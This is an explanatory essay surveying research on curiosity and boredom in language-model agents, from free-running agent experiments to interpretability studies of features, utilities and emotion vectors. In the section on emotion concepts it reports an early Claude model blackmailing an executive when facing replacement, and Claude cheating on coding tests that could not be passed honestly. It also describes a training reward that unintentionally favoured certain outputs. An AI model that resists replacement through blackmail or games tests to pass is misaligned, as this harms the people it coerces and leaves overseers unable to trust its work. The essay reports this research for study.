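Most models fell into what Kellogg calls collapse, sending nearly the same message over and over. Several kept offering to set the user a reminder. Kimi K2 drew one clock face after another. GPT-5 sometimes avoided collapse. In one conversation it followed its own plan, inventing a programming language, writing a five-part story and practising memory exercises.

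Breaking out of collapse, as some models did, is closer to boredom than collapse itself is. Bored people in experiments turned to whatever else was available, whereas many of the collapsed models had tools for drawing or searching the web and hardly used them. Kellogg considers whether collapse is a language model's form of boredom, like a child asking "are we there yet?" on a long drive. But the loop also made repetition likely, because it sent almost the same line every time and language models tend to continue patterns in their input.

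Kellogg suspects that training models to work as agents helps them break out. DeepSeek R1 regularly broke out, while DeepSeek V3, a similar model without R1's training in reasoning, did not. Claude Opus 4.1 is a counterexample, since it was popular for programming but couldn't reliably break out.

Opus 4.1 did not have this trouble in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025), which used a different prompt and loop. The prompt described an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that could do what it wanted. There was no countdown, and the agent could message a human operator, who replied briefly. The agent ended each cycle with a private note, which became its next input. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the runs into three kinds.

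| Model | Runs spent on projects | Runs spent experimenting on itself | Runs spent philosophising about itself | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

One o3 agent studied how ants find routes, designed an algorithm in which simulated ants also mark bad routes, and found four bugs in its code without being able to run it. A Gemini agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and redesigned the experiment.

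All six models had the same prompt and loop, so the models themselves probably account for most of the differences in behavior. The operator may account for some of them, because the models that wrote about themselves also sent the most messages, and the operator's replies could redirect them. For example, when the operator mentioned being mortal, an Opus agent started writing about how limited time creates meaning.

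Szeider didn't measure whether the agents learned anything, or whether they moved on once they stopped learning. Ten cycles may also be too few for boredom. The program warned agents when their notes became too similar, but this rarely happened. Asking the models about their inner lives would not have helped much, because when Szeider had all six rate the agents' histories from 1 (no experience) to 10 (experience as rich as a human's), ratings of the same history could range from 1 to 9.

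### One model, three instructions

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes experiments that varied the prompt given to agents that all used the same version of DeepSeek R1. Each run started with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. The agents had to find food, could reproduce, and died after at most 100 steps. They could leave written notes for others to read, edit or destroy. A run ended when the population died out or after 3,000 steps, and the researchers did five runs with each prompt.

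| Instruction | Notes written per agent | Steps the population lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Only the physical rules | 2.33 | 1,590 |
| Minimal guidance | 5.31 | 1,671 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 9.62 | 108 |

Encouraging creativity quadrupled the number of notes compared with giving only the rules. It also caused the population to die out, because the agents wrote instead of looking for food or reproducing. The notes were not especially original. Another model compared each note with all the earlier ones in its run and rated about the same share highly novel as with minimal guidance.

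The averages are not perfectly comparable, because almost all the agents in the creative runs were founders, while the long-lived populations included many generations of offspring, some of which may have starved before writing much. Still, the prompt clearly had a large effect. The agents that received only the rules also wrote some notes, so the motivational instruction can't explain all the writing, although their prompt listed note-writing as an available action.

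The agents' behavior also depended on what the program showed them at each step. With minimal guidance, they normally received only the current step and a short memory they had written themselves. When the program gave them the last 20 steps instead, they wrote 2.84 notes each rather than 5.31, and their populations lasted less than half as long. An observer comparing only these two groups might have concluded that one was more inventive by nature.

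Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, set its own tasks on a computer. It didn't look through the files around it unless the prompt encouraged it to be curious, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. It also repeated tasks that it hadn't recorded. Saving each task together with the action and the result produced the most varied work. The researchers describe the behaviour of a small model without measuring it, but here the model explored because the prompt encouraged it to, and much of the variety in its work came from what was saved in memory.

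### Thirty hours on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the richest behaviour. The researchers gave a coding agent, which they named Eko, control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko received text descriptions of the island and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. The main experiment had 13 separate 30-hour runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The world and the agent's context reset every hour, but its memory files remained.

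Eko invented many goals without being given one. It bowled the rock at cubes arranged like pins and used the ring as a basketball hoop. One agent surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Another decided its record of 50 juggling cycles didn't count because the cubes had never really left its hands, so it tried again under stricter rules.

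A file describing Eko's character included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." These lines could explain what Eko did, so Cloos and colleagues ran five agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt. They found no clear difference in the range of activities, so the description seems unnecessary for producing that range, at least for this model.

Other instructions remained, however. The template for Eko's memory included instructions to record hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them, which may have encouraged experiments. Whenever the agent stopped, the program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Cloos and colleagues introduced the hourly resets because agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. The apparent 30 hours of sustained interest therefore consisted of 30 one-hour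 sessions linked by notes.

The model also mattered. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 did far less, even with the full description of Eko's character. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. These agents ran in different coding programs, which could explain part of the gap. In a cleaner comparison of three Claude models, another model scored the agents' first ten hours for signs of play without knowing which model each agent used. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the much smaller Haiku 4.5. However, the score adds up all of an agent's playful episodes, so it partly measures how active the agent was.

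The results also don't fit a simple ranking of models by curiosity. In Kellogg's test, GPT-5 was the most inventive model and Opus 4.1 collapsed, but on the island a later Opus did far more than a later GPT. The different model versions may explain this, but the prompts and loops also differed, and even the same model, Opus 4.1, behaved very differently in two settings.

The agents did learn from their time on the island. Cloos and colleagues gave them four goals and compared them with 13 new agents. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the highest hill, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. They also did better at building many towers and at throwing a cube onto the hill, but not at building one tall tower. What they learned was stored in their memory files. One agent had discovered how to create extra cubes by throwing the rock hard, and it built six towers on average.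 After the researchers erased every mention of this trick from its files, it built two.

Six agents also found that a cube goes much higher when thrown mid-jump. The researchers hadn't known about this effect, because a coding model had added it while writing the island's software.

One agent shows that varied behavior does not always involve learning. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, it reviewed a list of the figures it had already made from cubes, chose one that was missing and built it. The figures included an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. But the agent had also wrongly recorded that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised itself not to waste time trying. In 30 hours it never set foot on a hill, and a large part of the island remained unexplored.

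### When is variety curiosity?

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that current language-model agents vary their actions without investigating anything in the full sense. Schmidhuber, who proposed early curiosity rewards, is a co-author. The paper reports no experiment of its own.

To explain the difference, Amayuelas and colleagues imagine two agents studying a new material. One thinks up many hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its prompt. The other holds competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts, and runs the experiment that would best distinguish between them. Only the second is curious by their definition, which has four requirements. They propose a behavioural test for each requirement, and the island experiment provides some evidence on most of the four.

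| Requirement | Proposed test | Evidence from the island |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how the surroundings will respond | Score predictions made before acting | Some written predictions, not scored systematically |
| Improve the predictions by observing | Errors fall more than in an agent denied the observations | Better results on three of four goals, but no measure of prediction |
| Choose actions for what they will teach | Prefer the more informative of two equally useful actions, until the experimenter disables the signal behind the preference | None |
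| Keep the improvement | Accuracy survives a cleared context, but not a cleared memory | Skills survived hourly resets and declined when researchers erased notes |

A fifth requirement, choosing what to investigate, applies only to open-ended curiosity. The third requirement is the most important here, because an agent could learn a lot by accident while doing things for other reasons. A few episodes on the island look like deliberate investigation. One agent noticed that throws in mid-jump went higher, reasoned that throws made while falling should go lower, tested this and was right. But nobody has checked whether Eko would generally choose an informative action over an equally useful one that taught it nothing.

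Language models' predictions usually improve as they read more observations in a prompt, and one could object that this is already learning. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that it may satisfy the first two requirements, but reply that it doesn't make an agent choose actions for what it would learn from them, and that the improvement disappears once the observations drop out of the context. Eko's files largely address the loss of observations, but the point about choosing actions is still open. By the paper's own standard, when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, one should conclude before testing only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", which is weaker than the paper's main claim that current agents are not curious.

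The definition doesn't require curiosity to be in the network. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, a system called WorldLLM meets all four requirements without changing the language model's weights. It keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each round of observations, and favours actions whose results those hypotheses predict badly. Much of the drive to explore would come here from the program around the model.

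### Can learning within a prompt supply the signal?

Choosing actions for what they will teach requires some measure of learning. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, asked whether a frozen network's predictions could provide one. They define the ideal measure as information gain, meaning how much an observation reduces uncertainty about how the environment works. Rewarding surprise instead also rewards noise:

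expected surprise = information gain + noise

Suppose a lamp in a new room is either always red or always blue, with equal probability, and a screen beside it shows one of eight colours at random.

| Observation | Expected surprise | Information gain | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, first look | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Lamp, second look | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen, any look | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits |

The screen would trap an agent rewarded for surprise, just as television static would. To avoid this, Elmoznino and colleagues propose a reward that measures how much an observation helps the network predict what comes later:

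reward = score for later predictions with the observation − score without it

The score is the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. If the lamp was red at first, keeping that observation in the prompt raises the predicted chance of red at the next look from one half to 1, which raises the score by 1 bit. Keeping an earlier colour from the screen doesn't improve the prediction, so its reward is zero.

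Elmoznino and colleagues proved mathematically that the method has a limit. A robot whose wheels slip, for example, can't be sure which room it will roll into. Seeing that it has reached the kitchen helps it predict that it will see a fridge next, even if it already knows the house perfectly. The robot is rewarded as if it had learned about the house, although it has learned only where it is. In environments where chance plays a part and each situation affects the next, no reward based on a limited number of such predictions can always equal the information gain on average. When each result depends only on the chosen action, as in a series of separate experiments, the proposed reward does approach the information gain as the record grows.

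Elmoznino and colleagues tested the method in three settings of this simpler kind. In one, an agent had to work out the shape of an unknown surface from measurements that were much noisier in some areas than in others. An agent rewarded for surprise went to the noisy areas and learned less than one that measured at random. The new reward worked about as well as training directly on the final test. The other two settings were the code-breaking game Mastermind and a game about finding out how different potions transform different stones. Rewarding surprise worked well in the ordinary versions of these games, but did worse than random choice when the researchers made some of the results unreliable. The new reward still worked well in both games with unreliable results.

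So learning within a prompt can supply a signal for curiosity, at least in settings like these. But the predicting networks were built for each setting, and none was a general language model. The signal was also part of the training loop, so the finished agent could explore without it. The negative result would apply on Eko's island, where a thrown cube stays where it lands, and would rule out an exact measure there, though perhaps not a useful approximation.

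### Imitating a curious person

These agents may instead be imitating people. Human writing has many castaways, inventors and restless children, so a language model placed on an island may continue the story as one of these characters would. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for what the 18 agents did. The small model in the study by Nachkov and colleagues chose to write a calculator, a password generator and several programs that test numbers, all common exercises in its training data. Eko's basketball, bowling and constellations are also familiar human pastimes.

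Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island was new and the agents learned things there that later helped them. This rules out simple replay but not a more general kind of imitation, since a model playing an inquisitive character would also investigate a new island and learn from it.

The two explanations make different predictions about when an agent will stop doing something. An agent with a working drive should tend to move on when its learning slows. An agent that only superficially imitates boredom would respond to cues that usually accompany boredom in stories, such as the number of repetitions, the hours that have passed or a line describing the character as restless.

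The island runs don't separate these possibilities. One agent made most of its discoveries in the first 13 hours, then spent the remaining time mainly on patterns and constellations, with a different one every hour. It may have changed because it had little left to learn, but by then its memory also held a long list of past activities, which could have had the same effect.

A better experiment would keep the cues the same and change only what there is to learn. Suppose a machine shows one of four symbols each time an agent presses a button, and the symbols follow a pattern that takes about 60 presses to work out. Every agent sees the same symbols, can leave for another activity at any time, and gains nothing by staying. Beforehand, half the agents read this machine's pattern, and the other half read an equally long pattern for a different machine. If agents respond only to repetition or the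 passing of time, both groups should leave at about the same point. If they respond to learning, those that already know the pattern should leave much sooner, and the others around the time they work it out.

To check when that happens, the experimenter could copy the agent every few presses and ask the copy to predict the next symbol, so the question doesn't affect the original. The prompt should not suggest that the agent bores easily, because an agent playing that part might leave as soon as it recognised the pattern. Even without that suggestion, an agent that imitates a curious person very well might pass the test. To pass, though, it would need some way of responding to its own lack of progress, and that would be a working drive even if the agent had acquired it by imitating people.

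## What can interpretability find inside the model?

An agent that leaves a task because it has stopped learning must have some way to detect that it has stopped. If the network itself detects this, researchers should be able to find a trace in its activations and change that trace to make the agent stay or leave. Studies of rewards, exploration, preferences and emotions in language models have come close to looking for such a trace.

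### How researchers find and test features

A probe estimates a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁ × activation 1 + w₂ × activation 2 + … + constant

To build a probe for repetition, a researcher would run the network on many texts, count the repeated phrases in each, and find the weights that best predict those counts from the network's activations. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information about repetition, but the network may not use it. Suppose one activation equals the number of repeated phrases and every later layer multiplies it by zero. A probe could read the number perfectly, yet changing that activation would never change the output.

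With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose a quantity in advance. This is a second network, like the one Deng and colleagues trained, that splits activity into thousands of candidate features. It learns by rebuilding the original activity from those features while keeping most of them switched off:

training loss = rebuilding error + β × total activity of the features

A larger β makes the autoencoder use fewer features at a time. Researchers still have to work out what each feature stands for, usually by reading the texts that activate it or by correlating it with something they have measured. With thousands of candidates, the best match may be a coincidence. The autoencoder may also spread one quantity over several features. It may leave out a quantity that adds little to the total activity, because doing so hardly raises the loss, and so it could miss a mild but constant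 drive.

Neither method shows what a feature does, so researchers also intervene. In ablation, they set a feature to zero and see what changes. If nothing changes, the feature may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may do the same job. If everything breaks, the feature may carry something that every task depends on. In steering, they add activity along the feature's direction. This can show that a feature can change behaviour, but the experimenter chooses how much to add, which may be far more than occurs in normal use.

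### An error signal inside Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for a learning signal in Meta's open model Llama 3 70B. The model played a simple game in which it went left or right to reach one of two places, then left or right again for a reward. Over 30 rounds it often found the best route. Its weights were frozen, so it learned from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt.

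The researchers compared the model's features with the error that drives Q-learning, which is the difference between what an action brings and what the learner expected. If a player expects 2 points from the last move of a round and gets 5, the error is 3. Once the player has learned to expect 5, the error is 0. One feature, a little before the middle of the network, had a correlation of 0.58 with this error. When the researchers switched it off, the model played worse and its choices looked less like a Q-learner's. Switching off the feature that matched the error least did not make the choices less like a Q-learner's. The researchers needed this comparison because each intervention also replaced the network's activity with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which could have harmed the model's play by itself.

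Similar features appeared when the model predicted the moves of an agent crossing a grid, and switching off four of them made its predictions much worse. They also appeared in a task with no rewards, in which the model read a random walk through a set of linked names and learned which names tended to follow which. Some of its features correlated with the errors a learner would make in predicting upcoming names.

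This is good evidence for a control signal inside a language model. The same kind of error can guide learning about a game, a grid or a list of names without representing any of them. The finding also bears on whether a network needs to represent value, since Llama had features that tracked Q even though its basic training only rewarded it for predicting text.

An error signal is only part of boredom. A network that got bored in the way Yudkowsky described would have to track both the size of its errors and whether they were shrinking. Demircan and colleagues looked for the error itself, and their game gave the model nothing else to do once it had learned everything.

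### A quantity the model hardly uses

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) studied exploration directly in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, using the game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements to make new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, so guessing at random soon stops working.

A player might choose an element because it has had little use so far. The researchers measured this as uncertainty, with a count-based formula much like the easily computed bonus that Agrawal and colleagues mention. A player might also choose an element because it leads to more new elements. "Human" leads to 83, for example, and "alien" to only one. The researchers call this empowerment, although the measure differs from the one in the Crafter experiments.

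In 500 tries, people found 42 elements on average and Llama 3.1 70B found 25. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, found 177. People's choices reflected both uncertainty and empowerment, which is an element's potential to open up new possibilities. Llama's choices reflected uncertainty and almost no empowerment, though one of its features tracked empowerment with a correlation of 0.55. A researcher who found that feature without seeing Llama play might have concluded that Llama preferred elements with high empowerment. Ablating the feature reduced empowerment's already small influence on Llama's choices, so the feature did affect them, but too little to make Llama explore well.

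The empowerment feature was in layer 72 of Llama's 80 layers. The feature that best tracked uncertainty was in layer 2, and the one that best predicted the model's choices in layer 1. Pan and colleagues infer that the model settles on a choice before it works out how empowering each element is. The order of the layers is weak evidence for this, because a feature can predict a choice that the network makes elsewhere. The success of o1 fits the explanation better, and so does the success of DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, which did about as well as people. But both models differ from Llama in many other ways.

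Ablating the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, leaving too few valid ones to measure its strategy. The researchers take this as a sign that the feature plays a fundamental role in the task. It may, but the loss of valid moves doesn't show what the feature contributes to the model's strategy.

### Preferences fitted to choices

Other researchers have looked for something closer to a complete set of values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or physicists discovering a new particle, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They put each pair to a model 20 times, half in each order, then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ that best explained the answers:

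chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

The function Φ turns the result into a probability. If x has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and y has an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8, the model should choose x about 79 per cent of the time.

For GPT-4o, utilities fitted in this way predicted 92.0 per cent of choices on held-out pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. The 92.0 per cent measures how consistent GPT-4o's answers are, and is based only on those answers. The researchers also trained linear probes on three Llama models to predict the utility of each outcome from the activations. On a model with one billion parameters, the probe did little better than chance. On one with 70 billion, it predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to them.

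A probe could predict a large model's preferences even if the model doesn't store them. A model that understands a sentence will represent whether the sentence mentions money, death or a mug. The probe could combine these facts into a good guess at the model's preference, just as a stranger could guess most people's preferences from the same descriptions. It would work better on larger models simply because they represent text in more detail. To show that the network computes a utility and acts on it, a researcher would have to change the utility and see the choices change accordingly. Forcing the model to choose between A and B could also exaggerate how definite its preferences are, because it can't answer that it has no preference.

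The method would miss boredom because it gives each outcome one utility, regardless of what came before. Suppose a model always preferred the song it had heard least recently. If a researcher asked it about songs in separate conversations, with no listening history, it would appear indifferent between them. The researcher could include the history in each description, but would then need a value for every possible playlist.

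### Emotion concepts in Claude

The most detailed causal evidence comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, chose 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who felt that way. The prompt banned the word itself and its direct synonyms. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations:

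vector for an emotion = average activity in its stories − average activity across all the emotions

The researchers also removed patterns that were common in neutral conversations. The resulting vectors responded to more than vocabulary. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the number in the message from a safe dose to a life-threatening one made the "afraid" vector more active and the "calm" vector less active.

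To test whether the vectors affected preferences, the researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the answers into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while Claude read an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, those shifts would change its chance of choosing the steered one from 50 per cent to about 77 per cent with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

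These shifts in Claude's choices could come partly from misreading the options, not only from changed preferences. In the preference experiment, the researchers added activity at a strength of 0.5, meaning half the normal size of the network's own activity. When they asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people, adding "blissful" activity at 0.3 made it call this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the description no longer mentioned fraud.

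Smaller pushes also changed Claude's behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. A push of 0.05 along the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, and the same push along "calm" reduced it to zero. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect did not depend only on whether an emotion was pleasant or unpleasant.

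In another experiment, Claude had to write programs for tasks whose tests could not all be passed honestly. In one run, the "desperate" vector became more active as attempts failed and less active once a cheat had passed. Across seven such tasks, changing the steering strength of this vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of the study, points out that emotions in animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, and argues that Claude's vectors change its output without doing this. The programming results partly answer the objection, because steering with "desperate" sometimes made Claude cheat while its reasoning stayed calm and methodical. The vector therefore changed its strategy, not just its tone, but a change of strategy doesn't show the broad reorganisation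 the critique describes.

### A passing emotion or a lasting state?

Boredom builds up over time, so a network that gets bored needs a way to track how things have been going. But the emotion vectors mostly reflect the current text. If Claude is writing about a frightened character, they represent the character's fear, and they may return to Claude's own reaction when the story ends. The same vectors are used for the emotions of the user, Claude and fictional characters.

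Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a longer-lasting state. They trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, including in conversations where the speaker hid it or talked about something else. On new conversations of the same kinds, the probe was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, against about 7 per cent by chance. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little recognisable emotion. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the artificial conversations, so its accuracy on new ones did not show what it was detecting.

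In a related experiment, researchers generated conversations in which a speaker felt one emotion and displayed another, expecting to extract vectors for the hidden emotion. The resulting vectors mostly responded to people denying an emotion. When the researchers turned up the one for sadness, a character whose grandmother had just died insisted that he was fine. Steering with these vectors had little or no effect on blackmail, which is further evidence that they do not represent concealed anger or desperation driving the model.

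A language model may not need a lasting emotional state, because it can recompute the relevant emotion from its whole prompt at each new token. Boredom could work this way too. If the network recalculated how little it had learned each time it chose an action, no single activation would stay high throughout a dull task.

### Is boredom among the emotions?

The 171 words include "bored", "restless", "listless" and "weary". When the researchers grouped the vectors by similarity, all four fell into a cluster of low-energy states. "Curious" is not among the words, although *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* lists curiosity as one of the study's concepts.

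Claude represents boredom in the sense that its internal activity shows a characteristic pattern when it reads about bored people. Its stated preferences also resemble those of someone who gets bored. Among the 64 activities, creating something that feels novel scored 2,446 and learning about entirely new topics scored 2,038, while tedious, repetitive work such as data entry scored 1,404 and working on something "genuinely boring" scored 1,159.

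The two vectors that predicted preferences well overall don't explain that gap. "Blissful" had almost the same reading for creating something novel (0.027) as for boring work (0.023), and the readings for "hostile" were also close (−0.021 and −0.024). Another vector, perhaps "bored", might explain it. But Claude was only reacting to descriptions, one of which included the word "boring". It could rank the options this way from its knowledge of what people dislike, without ever tiring of a task.

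The "desperate" vector is closer to a drive, because it responds to what is happening in a task and pushes Claude to try something else, but it doesn't behave like boredom. It became less active when the tests passed, so its activity should stay low through a hundred easy successes. A person would get bored, as people did when they won every round of rock-paper-scissors. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vector responded when Claude had used much of its token budget, which suggests that it tracks pressure more than a lack of learning.

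### A concept or an attitude towards it?

Chalmers (2025) argues more generally, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, that finding a system's concepts doesn't show which proposition the system has combined them into. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to know whether the system believes the proposition, wants it to be true, or is only supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers calls these relations attitudes, and proposes that researchers aim to build a running log of a system's most relevant ones.

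A feature for boredom represents the concept of boredom, so it could be active because the model is translating a novel about a bored clerk, predicting what a user will do next, or avoiding a tedious style. Anthropic's summary of the emotion study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), compares the model to a method actor, whose ideas about a character's feelings shape the performance. By this analogy, the concept can drive behaviour only when the model applies it to the character it is playing.

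The drive itself would be a feature that tracked a lack of progress and made the model more likely to switch. It need not involve the word "boredom" or stories about bored people. The proposed experiment with a four-symbol machine could distinguish this feature from one that responded only to repetition. After the same number of presses, an agent that knew the pattern from the start would have learned nothing from the machine, while another might still be working the pattern out. A feature that responded only to repetition would be equally active in both agents, but one that tracked a lack of progress would be more active in the agent that already knew the pattern.

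The researchers would then have to use steering to confirm that the feature affected behavior. Turning it up should make an agent leave a machine while it was still learning, and turning it down should keep an agent at a machine it had mastered. If an agent with the feature turned up complained of tedium but went on pressing the button, the researchers would have found only the concept of tedium. They would also have to check that the agent could still do other tasks, or they might run into the same problem Pan and colleagues had with the uncertainty feature.

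Even then, part of the value might have no feature. Chalmers suggests that a thermostat represents the current temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal that it should be 70. In a network, the representation could be an activation that estimates how much the system is learning, and the goal could be a fixed threshold in the weights. For example, a later layer might start favouring other activities when the estimate drops below 0.2. A probe could find the estimate, because it changes from moment to moment. It could not find the threshold this way, because a constant can't correlate with anything.

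Chalmers similarly distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time from dormant ones. In a neural network, he places active attitudes in the activations and dormant ones in the weights. People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep, and a model could likewise have an aversion to repetition that is absent from its activations until something repeats. A researcher who recorded the model's activations only during short, varied conversations would never observe the aversion while it was active.

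### How far a search can reach

These methods are best suited to finding a feature that represents the thing valued, which is one of the four places where a value could lie. They can also find a control signal inside the network, as Demircan and colleagues did with the error signal in Llama, but those researchers knew which quantity they wanted and had a formula for it. Boredom has no agreed formula, so a researcher might search for entropy and miss a signal for learning progress if the two diverged in the task.

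A disposition spread through the weights is much harder to find. If 1,000 small mechanisms each add 0.001 to the score of an unfamiliar action, together they add one point, enough to raise the action's probability from 50 to 73 per cent in a choice between two actions. Ablating any one mechanism would change that probability by about 0.02 percentage points, which no ordinary experiment would detect. An autoencoder might list some of the mechanisms under unrelated labels, such as a preference for a new file or a different search term, without revealing what they have in common.

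A value built into the training loop or the agent loop lies outside the network, so inspecting activations can reveal only its effects on the network, such as how the model represents a reminder that the agent loop inserted.

For these reasons, a failed search is weak evidence that a value is absent. How weak depends on how often the method would have found the value if it had been there:

chance that the value exists after a failed search = (p × m) / (p × m + 1 − p)

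Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a drive for novelty, then searches for one and finds nothing. If the search would miss 5 per cent of such drives, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If it would miss 70 per cent, the chance is still 41 per cent.

Researchers don't know how often a search for boredom would miss it in a network that had it. Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a lasting emotional state and didn't find one, but concluded that one might still exist in a form too complex for a linear probe, or in the stored information that the network retrieves from earlier in its prompt. Researchers could estimate the miss rate by training some networks to have a drive for novelty and counting how often a colleague who didn't know which networks had it failed to find it.

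## How could a value outside the model's features be detected?

An investigator looking for a value that no feature represents can read code, swap parts of the system, or compare versions of the model from different points in training.

### Reading the code

A value in the agent loop or the reward is often the easiest to find, because a person wrote it down. The main obstacle is access, since companies seldom publish the rewards they train on.

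Even with access, reading a reward may not be enough, because it can favour something its designers never intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often, and the habit later got worse. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then compared answers from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward for a nerdy style tended to score the answers that mentioned them higher.

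That reward was meant to encourage playful language, so reading it would probably not have revealed a preference for goblins. OpenAI found the preference by checking which answers the reward scored highly. By then the habit had spread to the weights, and goblins were becoming more common even in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI removed the reward, but only after GPT-5.5 had started training. Because the tendency was still in the weights, the company added an instruction to its coding agent's prompt to suppress the goblins, and published a command that removes the instruction.

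### The swap test

If the code is unavailable, or too complicated to predict from, an investigator can exchange the parts. Suppose two models each run in two agent loops, and the investigator counts how often the agent drops its topic for a new one. These numbers are invented:

| | Loop 1 | Loop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 42% | 12% |

effect of the loop: average of (40 − 10) and (42 − 12) = 30 points

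effect of the model: average of (42 − 40) and (12 − 10) = 2 points

The loop accounts for nearly all the difference. With 100 runs in each cell, both effects would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the 2-point effect could easily be due to chance, but the 30-point effect could not.

Someone who tested model A only in loop 1 and model B only in loop 2 would see 40 per cent for A and 12 per cent for B, and might mistakenly conclude that A is far more restless. The comparison of GPT, Kimi and Claude agents on Eko's island could mislead in the same way.

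The result would be harder to interpret if model B switched topics in 70 per cent of runs in loop 1, with the other numbers unchanged. The choice of loop would then make a difference of 30 points for A and 58 for B. This 28-point gap is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one part depends on the other. It could arise if loop 1 inserted a reminder after repeated failures and only B responded to it. B's switching could not then be divided into a share from the model and a share from the loop, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a share from its width and a share from its height. The average effects, 44 points for the loop and 16 for the model, would not describe either model.

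A swap can show that the loop is responsible but not which part of it, because loops differ in their prompts, memory and samplers. To find the part, an investigator has to change one at a time, as Chen and colleagues did when they deleted the record of an agent's latest call.

### Why explanations of the parts may not add up

Another approach would be to explain each component separately and combine the results. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that this fails for systems where several components or agents pass work to one another. The explanations come in different forms, such as a map of the important pixels in an image, a list of the words a model attended to, and a log of tool calls. These have no common scale, so an investigator can't compare them to tell whether a failure began with a misread image or a badly chosen tool.

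Errors also take time to show. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a mistake in perception constrains the agent's reasoning after two steps, affects its choice of tool after four and causes a failure after seven. An accurate explanation of the last action could therefore miss the mistake in perception that caused the failure.

They also criticise SHAP, a common way of dividing credit that measures what each part contributes to every possible combination of the others. Four parts give 16 combinations, but most of them don't work, because an agent that can't perceive anything can't plan. The swap test avoids this problem because every cell in the table is a complete system.

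Zhu and colleagues present an argument without an experiment, and their examples don't fully support their conclusion that system-level failures can't be reduced to explanations of components. The failure after seven steps has a chain of causes, which an investigator could find by correcting the first mistake and running the agent again. Pan's tweets fit a weaker version of the argument, since no single tweet explains why the tweets grew angrier. To find a drive for novelty, an investigator would similarly need to follow whole runs, including what the program passes from one step to the next.

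### Comparing versions of the weights

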